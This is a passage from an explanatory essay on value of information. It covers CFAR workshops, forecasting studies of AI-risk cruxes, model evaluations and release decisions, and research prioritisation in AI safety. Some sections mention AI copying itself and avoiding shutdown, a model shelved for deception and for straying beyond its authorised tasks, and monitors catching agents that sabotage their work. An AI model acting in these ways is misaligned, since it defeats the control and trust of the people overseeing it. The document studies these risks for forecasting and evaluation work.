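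When evidence about a drug is weak, a trial is valuable only if its result could change what doctors prescribe. If the new drug would add either 5.5 or 6.5 years, doctors would be just as unsure which, but they would prescribe it in both cases, so the trial would be worth nothing. The argument also requires that the money produces evidence and that somebody acts on it. A donor who funds an unproven charity that never measures its results learns very little. Askell recommends only that donors explicitly estimate the value of information from the start.

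### What participants reported

The checklist does not record whether the exercise ball helped. The most striking result in CFAR's documents is that Yudkowsky wrote four times as many words per day when he finally tried writing with a partner. CFAR does not record how long this lasted or whether the writing was as good. The increase measures the benefit of a writing partner, and VoI only helped persuade him to try one. Salamon's nagging might have persuaded him without VoI.

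Former participants described their experiences under CFAR's workshop announcements on LessWrong. One who attended in July 2012 used VoI to persuade friends to do some research before buying expensive things, and to judge how much effort to put into negotiating with clients. Another listed VoI calculations among the skills they used every day. Neither estimated how much they had gained from using VoI. The first said it was hard to know whether the skills had made a significant difference, and that they might just be rationalising when they felt happy to have gone.

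A freelance writer who went to the July camp reported that blog posts now took half as long to write. But the writer attributed this to productivity tools, such as a to-do list app and working in timed sessions, and did not mention VoI.

People who enjoyed a workshop are more likely to write about it, and those who paid $3,900 have a reason to believe it was worth the money. One sceptical reader pointed out that even camps that claim to "cure" homosexuality have testimonials. Another suggested selling some places cheaply to people who agreed to get either the real course or a seminar of impressive platitudes, then comparing what the two groups had achieved six months or a year later.

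Galef acknowledged in 2013 that nobody had done a rigorous long-term study of CFAR's material. CFAR did follow up with participants, but this could not isolate the effect of the VoI class, because they took more than a dozen other classes that weekend and spent their evenings talking to instructors and each other. Some said these conversations were among the most valuable parts of the workshop. To measure what the class added, CFAR would have to teach it to a random subset of participants, then compare how many new things each group tried and how many it kept doing.

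## Choosing cruxes, evaluations and experiments in AI safety

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They disagree widely about how likely that harm is, so one way to choose research questions is to look for those whose answers would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in two projects reported in 2024.

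### Questions that would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were experts worried about AI, and the other 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

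The two groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. By the end, the concerned participants' median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then scored each crux, C, by how much its answer would change a participant's probability of catastrophe, U:

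Score = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, here with logarithms to base 10. For example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%; if not, it will fall to 15.7%. This crux scores 0.0045 for her. Learning for certain whether there will be a catastrophe would score 0.217, so the crux would resolve about 2% of her uncertainty.

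The institute calls this score the value of information, but it covers only beliefs and leaves out what anyone would do with the answer.

The table gives the median share of uncertainty that some of the cruxes would resolve for each group.

| Crux, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
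| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 0.29% | 0.00% |

Each group's best crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Participants probably thought such a change would mean new evidence had appeared, but they could not say what that evidence would be, so a researcher can't investigate the crux directly.

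The third crux is more useful because evaluators can test for those abilities, and it matters to both groups. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics could not expect to move far on any crux, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

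The mathematics crux has now come true. It required AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs.

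Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. The forecasters of 2023 would have said that, however surprising, it was barely evidence either way. The median concerned participant gave it a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' figures for that risk were 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't.

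The participants may have been wrong about how they would react, though. They spent no more than ten minutes on most cruxes. One of these was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected such disasters to raise their estimate to 37%, but after an hour, the median was a drop to 17%. Concerned participants also rarely expected new policies to change their estimates much, but three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project did so because governments and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

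### Better questions from interviews

The institute's other project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes. The researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions. They turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to score them.

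The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). The best interview question, about whether AI would cause many deaths and the response would be ineffective, would resolve 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty. The best popular question, whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, would resolve 0.28%.

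That standard is easy to beat, because people choose questions on forecasting websites for many reasons, and few are trying to learn about extinction. The result also depends on eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. But it suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much its answer would change anyone's mind, and that asking experts directly for cruxes works better.

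A crux that predicts catastrophe may also be a poor guide to preventing it. Participants mostly treated each event as a sign of what the world would be like by then. Someone who believes strict AI laws would help might still become more worried on hearing that the US had passed them, because the government must have seen something alarming. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had already deprived many people of basic freedoms, such as voting or travelling. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that such an event might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk.

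### Moving a belief without changing a decision

An invented example shows how the belief score and VoI can conflict. A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is hazardous. Releasing a hazardous model would cause a loss of 100, and delaying the release to make the model safe would cause a loss of 20. The decision threshold is therefore a 20% chance of hazard, so the company plans to release the model. It can run one of two tests first.

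| Test | Chance of hazard after the test | Average change in belief | Uncertainty resolved | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 19% or 1%, equally likely | 9 points | 17% | 0 |
| D | 50% (4% of the time) or 8.3% (96% of the time) | 3.2 points | 7% | 1.2 |

Test C will either nearly double the estimated risk or cut it by 90%, and its belief score is about two and a half times that of test D. But, like the telephone survey in the advertising example, it cannot move the estimate across the threshold.

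Test D usually changes the estimated chance of a hazard very little, but one time in 25 it raises it to 50%. Releasing would then have an expected cost of 50, so the company instead delays at a cost of 20 and saves 30. A 4% chance of saving 30 is worth 1.2.

The same thing can happen with estimates of catastrophic risk. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity and a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For someone with that view, finding out which figure was right would have no value for policy, even if it ended the argument between the two groups.

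The institute treats the belief score as an intermediate step. McCaslin and colleagues propose finding informative questions first, then asking forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost. Calculating VoI requires those later answers.

### Evaluations and release decisions

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Before running one, a developer can write down which results would make it delay a release, limit who can use the model or add safeguards. If no result would lead to any of these actions, the evaluation may still be useful for something else, such as designing the next model.

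Some evaluations change release decisions. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

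These tests had some value, because a bad result was possible and OpenAI acted on it. How much value they had is much harder to estimate, because it depends on the harm the model would have done, which nobody will now observe, and on how likely a bad result seemed beforehand. An equally good test of a model that passed would have had no visible effect.

A reassuring result is worth little if the test would probably have missed the problem. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have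 detected a higher risk.

Suppose the company in the invented example uses an assessment that flags only 20% of hazardous models, along with 5% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag the company's model, the chance that the model is hazardous falls only from 10% to 8.6%. The assessment is worth 0.7, all of which comes from the rare cases where it does flag a model. If it caught 90% of hazardous models instead, a clean result would lower the chance of a hazard to about 1%, and the assessment would be worth 6.3, out of an EVPI of 8. Improving the assessment could therefore be worth far more than repeating it. A developer can estimate how often an assessment misses hazards by training a hazard into a model and seeing whether the assessors find it.

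A test's value also depends on who decides whether to release the model. If the company would bear only 30 of the 100 in harm, and the public the rest, the company would delay only if the chance of a hazard exceeded 67%. It would release the model even after test D put that chance at 50%. The test could spare the public a great deal of harm, but only if someone who counted the public's losses could delay the release.

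### Which step of an experiment to do first

VoI can also help a researcher decide what to do first within a project. Many people begin with the easiest step. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used to do this, but when he reached the hard part, he often found an obstacle that made the earlier work useless. His *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per hour about whether the project will fail.

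Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a monitoring program can catch an AI agent sabotaging its work. The project has three steps, which the researcher can do in any order, and it fails if any of them fails. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of failure per hour spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the agent to attempt sabotage | 4 | 50% | 12.5% |
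| Get the monitor to read the agent's records | 6 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Write a full set of test tasks | 20 | 95% | 0.25% |

Doing the steps in this order takes 16 hours on average, because half the time the researcher gives up after the first four hours. Starting with the step most likely to succeed and leaving the riskiest until last takes 29 hours on average. The project has about a 43% chance of success either way, but the first order leaves an average of 13 more hours for other work.

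Sometimes an easier step should come before a harder one. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a task, the easy one should come first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average (10% of 240), while the reverse saves 18 (60% of 30). If failures can appear at any point during a task, the researcher will find them slightly faster on the hard one, at a rate of 0.23 an hour against 0.21, so it should come first, though the order hardly matters when the figures are this close.

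A researcher can often learn whether a step will work without completing it. Before preparing a large dataset, they can look at a few thousand examples. If one component is difficult to build, they can temporarily replace it with one that uses information the real component wouldn't have, such as the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component.

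Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from one failure. A failed experiment may have tested only a thousandth of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed and whether the same reason would make the others fail too. He completed almost nothing in the year before he adopted this approach and about one project every four months afterwards, though he had made other changes too.

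Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he writes that the main aim early in a project should be to gain information quickly, and that testing a particular hypothesis can come later.

Neither rule determines whether a project is worth doing. A researcher who follows Steinhardt's advice could efficiently answer a question that affects no decision. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, chose questions for *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) by whether their answers could change what people do about AI. One of them is which experimental results would be important evidence about how hard it is to align AI (make it behave as people intend).

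### Judging research proposals

AI systems can now run many experiments themselves, so it would help if they could also choose which ones to run. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested models' ability to do this in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The researchers estimated that a human would agree on 77%.

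Guessing would give 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is about nine more correct answers than that. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it.

The labels record which proposal experts preferred. They don't measure VoI either, because nobody yet knows which proposal would have improved more decisions. People would disagree with the labels nearly a quarter of the time, so a researcher should be cautious about anyone's ranking of two similar proposals, including their own.

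### Research before there is a decision

Some AI safety researchers think it is a mistake to ask which decision a question will improve when people don't yet understand the problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He calls the aim of research at this stage "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense.

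Soares thinks that people are confused about advanced AI in the way mathematicians once were about infinity. In 1700, even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens when you add eight to infinity or subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. They could not have listed the possible answers and given each a probability, because the concepts needed to state them did not exist. Later mathematicians developed concepts that made such questions easy to think about.

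The usual reply is that VoI includes decisions that people will make later. If a clearer theory of how AI systems form goals would help a company decide in ten years' time whether to release a model, that benefit counts towards the theory's VoI today. Deconfusion may therefore have a very high VoI, even though nobody can yet name the decisions it would inform.

This makes the objection compatible with the theory, but it doesn't give a researcher a number. A theory with a 1% chance of improving a future decision by 1,000 is worth 10, while one with a 0.01% chance is worth 0.1. Few people could defend one of those probabilities over the other, and a researcher who likes the theory can always imagine another decision it might improve.

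In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues still see a place for research led by curiosity, but advise setting a time limit on it and then checking on a concrete task whether the new understanding helps. This test works for understanding that is useful within months, but it would have been a poor way to judge research on infinity, which took mathematicians far longer to make sense of.
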